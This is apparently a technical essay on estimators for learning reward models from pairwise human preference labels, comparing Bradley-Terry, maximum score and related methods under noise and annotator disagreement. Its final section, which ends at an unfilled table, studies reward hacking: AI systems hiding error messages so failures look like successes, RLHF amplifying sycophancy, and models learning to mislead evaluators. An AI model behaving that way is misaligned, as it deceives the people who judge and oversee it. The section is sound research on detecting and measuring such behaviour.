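Assuming that win rates vary smoothly reduces the number of labels needed, because a change near a tie must then spread to neighbouring pairs. With smoothness $s$, it must spread over a band of width about $\delta^{1/s}$, which raises the evidence per label to $\delta^{2+1/s}$. The smallest detectable error is then of order $n^{-s/(2s+1)}$. *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model* (Horowitz, 1992) achieves this rate by smoothing.

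By the same argument, maximum score does unusually well when annotators are clearly better than chance even on the closest pairs. Any change in the weights must then alter some win rates by a fixed amount, so the evidence is of order $\delta$ and the error shrinks like $1/n$. Manski and Thompson simulated such a case and estimated a rate of about $n^{-1.01}$. But people are usually least reliable on close pairs, so a developer shouldn't count on this rate.

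### Efficiency in simulations

Horowitz compared maximum score with a logit fit, which for preference data is the Bradley-Terry fit. Wang and Zhou (1995), in *Iterative Least Squares Estimator of Binary Choice Models*, reprint his results as variances and biases. With two normal features, logistic noise and one unknown weight whose true value was 1, the root-mean-square errors were:

| Labels | Logit | Maximum score | Smoothed maximum score |
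|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Logit would need about 150 labels to match maximum score with 1,000, and about 310 to match the smoothed version with 1,000. Wang and Zhou put the smoothed version's efficiency at 44% with 1,000 labels, but that figure excludes its bias. Including the bias lowers the efficiency to 31%.

Logit also had smaller errors than both versions of maximum score when the noise was uniform or followed a heavy-tailed $t$ distribution. Wang and Zhou suggest that logit did well because the features were normally distributed. They leave out a fourth design from Horowitz, in which the noise varied with the features, so their comparison does not cover the conditions that maximum score is meant for.

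The loss is much smaller for estimators that assume a common link. In a simulation by Klein and Spady with 100 labels and normal noise, their estimator had a variance of 0.0153, compared with 0.0120 for probit, the correct model. Its efficiency was therefore 78%, which means it would need about 28% more labels to match probit's variance. The features weren't normal, so Cosslett's bound may explain part of the loss, as may the small sample.

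Wang and Zhou's method alternates between fitting an increasing link and running a least squares regression. On Horowitz's logistic design with 1,000 labels, its efficiency was about 81% with bias included. With the $t$-distributed noise, its error was smaller than logit's (0.068 compared with 0.078). Wang and Zhou give a heuristic argument for a convergence rate of $n^{-1/2}$ but no full proof.

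Manski and Thompson simulated both constant noise and noise whose spread depends on the features, and measured the error in the direction of two weights, in radians. With 400 labels and constant logistic noise, the typical error was 0.17 for maximum score and 0.10 for logit. When the noise grew in proportion to the reward difference, the error was 0.03 for maximum score and 0.17 for logit. Logit's bias in that case stayed at 0.13 as the sample grew from 50 to 400 labels, so more labels would not have reduced it.

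But this is the same unusually favourable case as before, because annotators judge close pairs as reliably as easy ones. When the noise shrank as the reward difference grew, logit again did better, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.20 for maximum score. Noise that varies from pair to pair therefore does not by itself justify using maximum score.

### When a biased fit is still more accurate

A wrong link gives the Bradley-Terry fit a bias that doesn't shrink, but a consistent estimator can still have a larger total error for a long time. Suppose the bias is 0.05 and the random errors have size $n^{-1/2}$ for the Bradley-Terry fit and $n^{-1/3}$ for maximum score. The two are equally accurate when

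$$0.05^2+\frac1n=n^{-2/3},$$

which happens at about 7,400 labels. With fewer, the biased fit is more accurate. The crossover depends strongly on the size of the bias:

| Bias of the Bradley-Terry fit | Smoothed maximum score is better after | Maximum score is better after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 180 labels | 850 labels |
| 0.05 | 1,300 labels | 7,400 labels |
| 0.025 | 8,100 labels | 62,000 labels |

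Halving the bias raises the crossover for maximum score by a factor of between eight and nine. The crossover also depends on the constants. With those from the politeness example, a bias of 0.05 puts it at about 66,000 labels instead of 7,400.

An estimator with an 11% efficiency loss overtakes the logistic estimator much sooner. Its variance is $1.11/n$, so if the logistic estimator has a bias of 0.05, the alternative has lower mean squared error after about 44 labels. Large-sample formulas aren't reliable for so few labels, but the result suggests that variance is rarely a good reason to avoid a common-link estimator on a dataset of thousands of pairs. Training problems and a false common-link assumption are better reasons.

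Cosslett's simulations from 1986, which Wang and Zhou also reprint, show an actual crossover. The features had a skewed, exponential distribution and the true weight was −2. The root-mean-square errors were:

| Noise and number of labels | Probit | Maximum score | Rank correlation | Cosslett's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 250 | 0.35 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Normal, 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
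| Skewed, 250 | 1.24 | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Skewed, 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

With skewed noise, probit was more accurate than maximum score and rank correlation at 250 labels. At 1,000 labels, rank correlation had half of probit's error, and maximum score had slightly less error than probit. Most of probit's error at 1,000 labels was a bias of 0.57.

When the noise was symmetric but heavy-tailed, a milder departure, maximum score still had a much larger error than probit at 1,000 labels (0.59 compared with 0.34). If its error kept shrinking at the cube-root rate, maximum score would need at least 45,000 labels to become more accurate than probit. Rank correlation was already more accurate than probit at 1,000 labels, with an error of 0.26.

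A reward model developer can repeat the earlier check on increasing fractions of the data, each time collecting new labels for the pairs that the two fits order differently. If the Bradley-Terry fit does worse relative to the other fit as the fraction grows, its bias is starting to outweigh its lower variance.

### Reducing the variance but not the bias

Another option is to keep the Bradley-Terry model and make better use of the labels. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, first train a more flexible auxiliary model $\hat p$ to predict annotators' choices. They then add two terms to the usual loss $\ell$ for each labelled pair $w$:

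$$\ell(w,y)\;-\;\mathbb E_{\hat p}\big[\ell(w,\tilde y)\big]\;+\;\mathbb E_{w'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\mathbb E_{\hat p}\big[\ell(w',\tilde y)\big].$$

The second term is the expected loss on the same pair under the auxiliary model, with $\tilde y$ a label drawn from that model's predictions. The third is the same expected loss on new pairs $w'$, which the reference model can generate without limit. If the labelled pairs also came from the reference model, these two terms cancel on average, so they don't change the target of the fit. In a particular dataset, they correct for labelled pairs that happen to be unrepresentative.

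In large samples, this helps only if the preference model is wrong. A correct model's expected gradient is zero on every pair, so it doesn't matter which pairs end up in the dataset. A wrong model's prediction errors cancel only when averaged across pairs, so an unusual selection of pairs pulls the fit away from its large-sample limit. Ye and colleagues prove that their method lowers the variance around that limit when the model is wrong and the auxiliary model is accurate enough.

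The limit is still the one the wrong model implies, so any misordering in it remains. In the example with a bias of 0.05, random error accounts for about 5% of the Bradley-Terry fit's squared error at the crossover. Removing all the random error would move the crossover from 7,400 to 8,000 labels.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, with a GPT model as the judge. It won 78% to 81% of comparisons against DPO, depending on the sampling temperature, and 53% to 64% against the strongest alternative, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels. It also won over 80% against a DPO variant with the same base loss, so the choice of loss doesn't explain the gain. The gains were smaller on Reddit summaries, where the reference model wasn't the one that had produced the labelled responses. The cancellation depends on the two being the same model.

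These gains are large, given that the method's theory predicts only less sampling noise. The auxiliary model may have helped in other ways, such as by making the fit less sensitive to individual wrong labels.

### Ranking a fixed set of responses

The cube-root rate comes from estimating feature weights that must also order new pairs. If annotators judge the same few responses repeatedly, a majority vote can order them without any features, and the number of labels needed depends mainly on how closely matched the responses are.

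Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, study this problem for noise that is independent across responses and has the same log-concave distribution for each. Log-concave distributions include the normal, logistic and Gumbel, but not the Cauchy. The aim is a ranking that misorders only responses whose rewards differ by less than $\varepsilon$. If $V$ is an upper bound on the noise variance and each annotator ranks all the responses, the worst-case number of rankings is of order

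$$\frac{V}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many rankings. Their algorithm achieves this without knowing the shape of the noise, only the bound $V$. The hard cases in the proof that no algorithm can do better have Gumbel noise, the Bradley-Terry case. Knowing that the noise was logistic would therefore save at most a constant or logarithmic factor in the worst case.

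If annotators name only the best response, the number of labels needed grows to order $V/(P_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$, where $P_{\min}$ is the probability that they choose the response least likely to win. If the weakest of four responses wins only 2% of the time, the extra factor $1/P_{\min}$ is 50. An earlier bound by Saha and Gopalan avoids this factor because it measures gaps in $e^r$ instead of in the reward $r$. Those gaps are tiny among poor responses, so misordering them adds little to the measured error.

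The bounds show how the number of labels scales, but the algorithm's stopping rule is far too conservative for estimating how many labels are needed in practice. For two responses with Gumbel noise and a reward difference of 0.5, a majority vote of about 45 labels is right 95% of the time. The algorithm would require about 9,700 labels to guarantee the same confidence with $\varepsilon=0.5$.

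## Labels from annotators who want different things

The label counts in the previous section assume that all annotators share one true reward. In practice, some annotators report the shared reward more noisily than others, and some have different true rewards for the same response. Differences in noise do little harm if developers assign annotators to pairs at random. Differences in true reward are harder to handle, because developers must first decide what a single ordering should mean when annotators disagree.

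### Differences in care

Suppose annotator $k$ chooses the first response with probability $\sigma(\gamma_k\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward difference shared by all annotators and $\gamma_k>0$ measures how careful the annotator is. If developers assign annotators at random, the win rate on a pair is the average of these curves, $\mathbb E[\sigma(\gamma\Delta)]$. This average is the same increasing function of $\Delta$ for every pair and equals one half at $\Delta=0$. The common-link and median assumptions therefore both hold, so maximum score, rank correlation and the estimators that fit the link still recover the ordering.

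However, the average is not logistic. If half the annotators have $\gamma=3$ and half have $\gamma=0.3$, the better response wins 76.4% of the time at a reward difference of 1 and 88.4% at a difference of 4. A logistic curve that gives 76.4% at a difference of 1 would give 99.1% at a difference of 4. The Bradley-Terry fit can then misorder responses, just as it can with any other wrong link.

Many labelling projects send difficult pairs to their best annotators. Suppose careful annotators label a pair with a reward difference of 0.5, and careless annotators label a pair with a reward difference of 1.5. The better response wins 81.8% of the time in the first pair but 61.1% in the second, so no common link exists and rank correlation can fail. The median assumption still holds because every annotator is right more than half the time. Developers who route pairs this way can use maximum score,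 or the within-group version of rank correlation with one group per annotator type.

### Choosing a target

When annotators' tastes differ, the usual target is a response's average utility, the mean of all annotators' true rewards for it. Aouad and colleagues justify this target with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a sum of individual utilities from a few axioms about rational and impartial choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar result for language models, that a single reward gives a well-defined problem only if it is a weighted sum of the annotators' rewards, up to a constant. It also shows that DPO doesn't maximise average utility.

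Average utility has a weakness as a target because an annotator's choices reveal rewards only in units of that annotator's own noise, so strong preferences and careful labelling look the same. If two annotators disagree equally strongly about a pair, but one is twice as careful, their measured reward differences might be 2 and −1, and the average then favours the careful annotator's choice. All the results below about average utility use these noise-based units.

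When annotators have different tastes, their pooled labels generally don't follow a common link. Suppose two equally large groups have linear rewards over two features, with weights $(4,1)$ and $(-2,1)$. The average weights are $(1,1)$, so one extra unit of either feature raises average utility by 1. But a response with an extra unit of the first feature wins 55.1% of the time, because the groups disagree about that feature, while one with an extra unit of the second wins 73.1% of the time.

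### What the Bradley-Terry fit returns

In a round robin, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins, whatever produced the win rates. Voting theorists call a response's average win rate its Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fit orders responses by Borda count when annotators differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't include.

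Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that this can discard strength of preference. If annotators choose without error, a response's Borda count is, in effect, the share of responses that an annotator ranks below it, averaged over all annotators. A response that someone finds intolerable therefore counts the same as one that this person merely likes least. They note that this may neglect a minority with urgent needs but also prevents a few people with extreme views from dominating.

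The Borda count can disagree with average utility even when the majority agrees with it on every pair. The win rates of 51%, 51% and 99% from the earlier example can come from these three groups, who choose without error:

| Share of annotators | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 49% | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

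A has the highest average utility, but its Borda count is 51%, and B's is 74%. As before, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, while maximum score gets the order right.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose collecting several labels per pair and training only on the majority choice. In a round robin, the fit then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, which puts A first. This needs many labels on close pairs, since a majority of three annotators would choose A over B only 51.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues argue that datasets with one label per pair already have the required form. But one annotator's label may not match the majority choice, and a reward model that pools information across similar pairs still averages over annotators.

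### Why strong preferences count for less

With normally distributed features, the bias has a simple formula. Applying Stein's lemma to each annotator's choice curve, Aouad and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry weights are proportional to

$$\mathbb E_\beta\big[w(\beta)\,\beta\big],\qquad w(\beta)=\mathbb E_x\big[\sigma'(\beta\cdot x)\big],$$

where $\beta$ now varies between annotators. The slope $\sigma'$ is largest when a choice is close to a coin flip, so $w(\beta)$ is large for annotators who are often undecided and small for those with strong preferences.

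In the two-group example with independent standard normal features, $w$ is 0.089 for the group with weights $(4,1)$ and 0.141 for the group with $(-2,1)$. The fit is proportional to

$$0.089\,(4,1)+0.141\,(-2,1)\approx(0.073,\ 0.230),$$

which is 27° away from the direction of the average, $(1,1)$. It gives the first feature less than a third of the weight of the second and misorders 15% of pairs.

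As an annotator's weights $\beta$ grow, $w(\beta)$ shrinks in proportion, so the product $w(\beta)\,\beta$ levels off at a length of about 0.4. Aouad and colleagues write that annotators with extremely strong preferences are ignored in the limit, but under this formula their influence stops growing rather than falling to zero. A developer who thinks that large measured weights mostly reflect careful labelling might even prefer this cap on influence.

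### When maximum score recovers the average

Maximum score recovers the order of average utility if tastes are symmetric about their mean. For a given pair, let $t$ be the difference in average utility and $D$ an annotator's deviation from it, so that this annotator's own reward difference is $t+D$. A randomly chosen annotator picks the first response with probability

$$g(t)=\mathbb E\big[\sigma(t+D)\big].$$

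Symmetry means that $D$ and $-D$ have the same distribution. Since $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$,

$$g(0)=\mathbb E[\sigma(D)]=\mathbb E[\sigma(-D)]=1-\mathbb E[\sigma(D)],$$

so $g(0)=\tfrac12$. The function $g$ is increasing, so the first response wins more than half the time exactly when its average utility is higher. This is the median assumption, with average utility as the true reward. The spread of $D$ can differ from pair to pair, so $g$ can differ too, and the common-link assumption can fail.

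Aouad and colleagues state the symmetry condition for each response separately, but the proof requires it for the differences between responses. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators have utilities that deviate from the average by −1, 0 and 1 on the first response and by 0, 1 and −1 on the second. Each set of deviations is symmetric, but the differences are −1, −1 and 2. If the two responses have the same average utility, the first wins only 47.3% of the time. For linear rewards, symmetry of the whole vector of deviations in the weights is enough. Normally distributed weights, the standard model of varied tastes in economics, satisfy this condition.

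The Bradley-Terry fit can find the wrong direction even when annotators' weights are symmetric about their average, as the two groups in the example are about $(1,1)$. With independent standard normal features, the fit finds the right direction if a stricter symmetry holds. Among annotators whose weights have the same component in the average direction, the remaining deviations must be symmetric about zero. In the example, the group that likes the first feature has the larger component in the average direction, so the condition fails.

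For a linear reward, maximum score converges to the direction of the average weights if tastes are symmetric and feature differences have positive density around zero. The proof of the $n^{-1/3}$ rate also requires bounded features with bounded density, and some share of annotators close to the average in every direction. The two-group example fails this last requirement because everyone is 3 units from the average on the first feature. The estimator is still consistent there, but it can need very many labels. A response that is 2 units better than another on the first feature and 1 unit worse on the second has an average utility 1 higher, but it wins only 50.3% of the time. It would take about 120,000 labels on that pair to confirm, by two standard errors, that it wins more than half the time.

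With thousands of features, the bound is useless for choosing dataset size, because its constant contains a ratio of two radii raised to a power proportional to the number of features. One radius encloses all feature differences, and the other encloses a region where their density stays above a minimum.

### The digital-twin experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated people whose tastes they hadn't constructed to be symmetric. They took 200 personas from a collection of more than 2,500 "digital twins", each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. The researchers then fitted a vector of 2,880 weights to each persona's probabilities and treated the average vector as the truth.

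They then simulated labels from randomly chosen personas and fitted the average direction, with these results:

| Taste variance | Angle from truth, Bradley-Terry | Angle from truth, maximum score | Pairs misordered, Bradley-Terry | Pairs misordered, maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
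| 12 times | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The share of misordered pairs is a more useful measure than the angle. If feature differences were spread evenly in all directions, an angle of 63° would misorder 35% of pairs. The actual share was a third of that, which means much of the angle must lie in directions where answers seldom differ.

Maximum score did better throughout, but I doubt that differences in taste explain most of the gap. Two random personas' choice probabilities differed by only 10 percentage points on average. The Bradley-Terry fit was already 63° off before the researchers amplified the differences in taste, and multiplying the variance in taste by 12 added only 11°. The two methods' learning rates also differed by a factor of 100, so the Bradley-Terry fit may have been further from its optimum. A run in which every persona has the same weights would separate these explanations,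 because differences in taste could not cause any gap that remained.

The experiment also included a method that uses information about which annotator gave each label. It applies expectation-maximisation (EM), alternating between sorting annotators into $K$ groups and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each group. With two groups, it improved on the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit but not on maximum score. It did worse with three or five groups than with two. Each annotator gave only five labels, which is little evidence for assigning anyone to a group.

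These figures come from the October 2025 version of the paper. Aouad and colleagues presented a retitled version at ICML 2026. Its main argument is still that the standard fit gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

### When tastes are lopsided

Symmetry is least plausible when something matters a lot to a few people and a little to everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of them from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but those who need it benefit greatly from the information.

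Suppose 70% of annotators gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 5. Its average utility is $0.7-1.5=-0.8$, but with logistic noise it wins

$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-5)=51.4\%$$

of choices. Maximum score prefers the option, and so does the Bradley-Terry fit. Aouad and colleagues use an example of this kind against the Bradley-Terry fit, but their own estimator fails on it too. With only two options, both methods do no more than follow the majority. Increasing the minority's loss from 5 to 500 would leave the win rate above 51%.

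Repeated labels can sometimes show that tastes are asymmetric. If a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward satisfies the median assumption, so tastes can't be symmetric. Xiao and colleagues give the classic case, in which three equally large groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A, and C-A-B, and each majority is two thirds. With 200 labels per pair, each majority would be almost five standard errors above one half. But the absence of a cycle is weak evidence that tastes are symmetric, and the 70/30 example can't produce one.

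A more direct check needs many labels from each of a few hundred annotators. We can fit a reward for each annotator, either separately or with partial pooling, and then compute the mean and median reward difference across annotators for each held-out pair. Maximum score is likely to misorder the pairs on which the mean and median have opposite signs, as in the 70/30 example, where the mean is −0.8 and the median is 1.

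### Modelling the spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. If annotators' rewards are normal and independent across responses, the first response wins with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right).$$

This lets the noise vary between pairs, but it still assumes symmetric tastes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons alone don't identify the shared scale of the means and standard deviations. It sets the scale with two extra labels per response, one for whether the response's quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. A developer who needs only the ordering can skip these labels.

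A wide spread in the rewards a model predicts for a response can be a sign that annotators wanted different things. In Anthropic's dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the mean explained 89% of the variation in rewards for a model trained on the helpfulness labels and 77% for one trained on the harmlessness labels, but 53% for one trained on both.

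They then tested prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of these prompts. A version that predicts a distribution of scores for each response cut this to 13% when they used the bottom 1% of that distribution as the score. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. This scoring method is meant to favour responses that hardly anyone objects to, so it does not estimate average utility.

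### What comparisons alone cannot reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons, even with unlimited labels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much utility this can cost. They assume that each annotator's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that annotators choose according to $\sigma(\tau(u_1-u_2))$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their rewards for the two responses and a larger $\tau$ means less noise. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by what the method achieves, in the worst case. If each annotator labels one pair and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

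$$\frac{\tau/4}{\sigma(\tau)-\tfrac12},$$

which is 1.08 for $\tau=1$, 2.5 for $\tau=5$ and 5.0 for $\tau=10$.

The proof uses an example with one good response among ordinary ones. Suppose $\tau=5$ and about 20% of annotators value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A's average utility is 0.20, and each other response's is 0.08. But the minority's strong preference for A exactly offsets the majority's weak preference against it, so the labels for every pair split 50/50 and no estimator can identify A from them.

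The Bradley-Terry fit can do worse than this minimum. Without a limit on divergence from the reference model, its distortion is at least about $\tau$ when $\tau$ is large and never more than the square of the bound above. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially in $\tau$. Suppose, again with $\tau=5$, that annotators value three responses as follows:

| Share of annotators | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
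| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

A beats C in 3.2% of comparisons and B beats C in 3.6%. If C appears in the data hundreds of times as often as A or B, these comparisons largely determine the fit, which ranks B above A. If the reference model hardly ever produces C, the divergence limit leaves the policy to choose mainly between A and B, and it chooses B, whose average utility is less than a sixth of A's. Annotators prefer A to B in 71% of direct comparisons, so maximum score would order all three correctly.

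Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem by not fitting a reward at all. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the same divergence limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the minimum. For rewards between 0 and 1, the logistic curve satisfies

$$\sigma\big(\tau(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\tau}{4}\,u-\big(\sigma(\tau)-\tfrac12\big)\,v .$$

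The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the best policy, which gives a lower bound on its average utility relative to the best possible. With $\tau=5$, Nash learning achieves at least 39% of the best possible average utility. This worst-case guarantee doesn't require symmetry, but it doesn't produce an ordering of responses.

Also recording response times can remove the limit, because they contain information about how strong a preference is. People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that, under its model, choices and response times together lead to a decision with the highest average utility as the data grow.

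### Using annotators' identities

Knowing which labels came from the same person also helps. In the hidden-response example, suppose each annotator compares A with two other responses. About 31% would choose A both times, compared with 25% if the labels were independent coin flips. Only A shows this pattern, which distinguishes it from the other responses. For a similar reason, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* recommends asking annotators about three or more responses at once, which makes hidden types of annotator identifiable. It then uses a version of EM to train a separate policy for each type.

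The most general approach is a random-coefficient model, which estimates the whole distribution of weights among annotators and then takes its mean. It doesn't need symmetry, but without a formula for the distribution, its convergence rate gets worse as the number of features grows, as in the $n^{-1/k}$ rate mentioned earlier. Assuming normally distributed weights restores the usual rate but leaves a covariance matrix to estimate, which has more than four million separate entries with 2,880 features. If the weights are normal, tastes are symmetric, and maximum score can find the average direction without this matrix.

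A more practical option is to separate care from taste with a few parameters per annotator. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, give judge $k$ the following score for item $i$:

$$S_{ki}=\gamma_k\,\mu_i+\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}U_{k\ell}\,V_{i\ell}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is item $i$'s average score across judges, $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly judge $k$ follows that average, and the sum describes disagreement along $r$ shared dimensions, such as a preference for longer answers. To keep these parts distinct, $\gamma$ must average 1, the disagreements must average zero across judges, and the item scores $V$ must be uncorrelated with $\mu$. With repeated comparisons, the estimates converge at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ and have ordinary confidence intervals. But the method still assumes that each judge follows a logistic curve and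 that each judge's comparisons link all the items together.

They compared the full model with a version that allows only care differences and with a Bradley-Terry fit that ignores who judged what. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons:

| Dataset | Bradley-Terry | Care differences only | Care and taste differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| MT-Bench | 70% | 70% | 76% |
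| UltraFeedback | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| In-house data | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Accounting only for how careful each judge is made almost no difference on the three public datasets, so those judges seem to disagree mainly in taste. The model predicts individual judges better, but this doesn't show that its average ranking is closer to the truth. The method ranks a fixed list of items, such as chatbots, and would need further work to score new responses.

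By contrast, correcting only how each annotator uses a rating scale doesn't change the ordering. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) starts from a shared reward model and fits a slope and an offset for each of 1,394 people who had rated responses from 0 to 100. It pulls each person's estimates towards the average, especially when that person gave few ratings. This reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.6%, but accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3% because stretching or shifting one person's scores can't change which of two responses scores higher, as long as the slope is positive.

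Annotator identities show who disagrees but not why. Yu and colleagues describe a coding question with a correct but terse answer and a polished answer that contains a fatal bug. An expert prefers the correct answer and two general-purpose judges prefer the polished one, so the correct answer wins only 31% of pooled comparisons. Their model's average ranking also puts the buggy answer first. The expert's dissent appears in the model as a difference in taste, although the other two judges may have missed the bug.

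## Labels on outputs that mislead the annotator

All the estimators so far assume that annotators err around the true reward. Some responses break that assumption because they look better than they are. A faulty program may pass the few tests an annotator has time to run, or a wrong answer may come with a persuasive argument. The most important case is reward-hacked outputs, which gain approval in these ways instead of by being better.

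### What the labels measure

Let $r$ be a response's true reward and $b$ the amount by which annotators overrate it. They choose response A over response B with probability

$$F\big((r_A-r_B)+(b_A-b_B)\big).$$

The label probabilities are the same whether the true reward is $r$ and annotators overrate outputs by $b$, or the true reward is $r+b$ and annotators overrate nothing, so labels alone can't separate $r$ from $b$. The earlier guarantees still hold, but for the perceived reward $r+b$. Maximum score, rank correlation and the estimators that fit the link recover the perceived ordering under their usual assumptions, as does the Bradley-Terry fit when the link is logistic.

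If A is truly better, the order flips when

$$b_B-b_A>r_A-r_B.$$

Suppose output A's true reward is 0.5 higher than output B's, but annotators overrate B by 0.9. With a logistic link, they prefer A only 40.1% of the time. More labels make this estimate more precise but don't correct the ordering, so A's expected share is two standard errors below one half after 100 labels and 20 standard errors below after 10,000.

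Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that when annotators see only part of what an AI system did, the best policy under the learned reward is the one whose behaviour looks best to them. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a logistic link. In one of their examples, an AI system installing software can hide its error messages. If success is worth 1 and failure −1, and annotators who see no error message assume an 80% chance of success, they value a log with no errors at $0.8-0.2=0.6$ and so overrate a hidden failure by 1.6. They prefer a hidden failure to an openly reported one 83% of the time, and can't tell a hidden failure from a real success.

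### When only some annotators are misled

Suppose a worse response misleads a share $h$ of annotators, who all choose it, while the others choose correctly with probability $p$. The majority is right only if

$$(1-h)\,p>\tfrac12,\qquad\text{or}\qquad h<1-\frac{1}{2p}.$$

| Accuracy of the other annotators | Largest share the response can mislead |
|---|---|
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |
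| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 44% |

Close pairs are the most vulnerable, because a small group of misled annotators can reverse their order. Hiring more annotators from the same pool doesn't help, since $h$ stays the same.

Below the threshold, the median assumption holds, so maximum score still recovers the right order. The other estimators may fail, because misleading responses lower the win rate on only some pairs. In the earlier example with win rates of 51%, 51% and 99%, A could be clearly better than B and C even though B and C each mislead 48.5% of the annotators who compare them with A. The Bradley-Terry fit and rank correlation then rank B first. Above the threshold, maximum score also fails to recover the right order.

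### Why training makes the problem worse

A reward model may look accurate when developers test it because misleading outputs are rare at that point. Suppose 2% of the reference model's responses are misleading. If both responses in each pair come from that model, only about 4% of pairs contain one misleading response and one sound one, so a developer could reasonably think the median assumption is nearly true.

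Suppose the reward model scores misleading responses above all others. Choosing the best of 16 samples then returns a misleading one 28% of the time, and choosing the best of 64 does so 73% of the time. Training a policy has a similar effect. If misleading responses score one point higher than the rest and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.25, the optimal policy multiplies their odds by $e^{1/0.25}$, about 55, which raises their share from 2% to 53%. New labels on this policy's outputs would violate the median assumption about half the time.

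Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general condition. They study sycophancy, by which they mean agreeing with a user's false belief, but the formula applies to any unwanted trait. Let $g$ be 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for others. In the notation used here, training changes the trait's frequency by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(g,\;e^{r_\theta/\lambda}\big)}{\mathbb E\big[e^{r_\theta/\lambda}\big]},$$

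with both terms computed under the reference model. The trait spreads if responses that have it carry more of the exponential weight.

When $\lambda$ is large, average scores determine which kind of response training makes more common. As $\lambda$ falls, a few very high scores can determine this instead. Suppose half of the reference model's responses correct the user and all score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 95% of these score 0 while 5% score 4. At $\lambda=2$, training lowers the share of agreeing responses from 50% to 44%. At $\lambda=1$, it raises that share to 58%. A developer who checked only $\lambda=2$ would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

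Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest AI system, even if all of that feedback is correct. One system may report what it believes while another predicts what its evaluators would accept. The two can give identical answers wherever the evaluators judge correctly and differ only on questions that the evaluators get wrong.

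### Evidence from people judging trained models

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgment. For the questions, the reward came from either a reward model trained on judgments of this task or a general one trained on chatbot votes. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study showed that people mostly relied on simple tests.

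The researchers then hired 35 evaluators for the questions and 10 students for the programs, and sampled 250 problems per task. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The study compared their judgments with known correct answers:

| Task and training reward | Judgments wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
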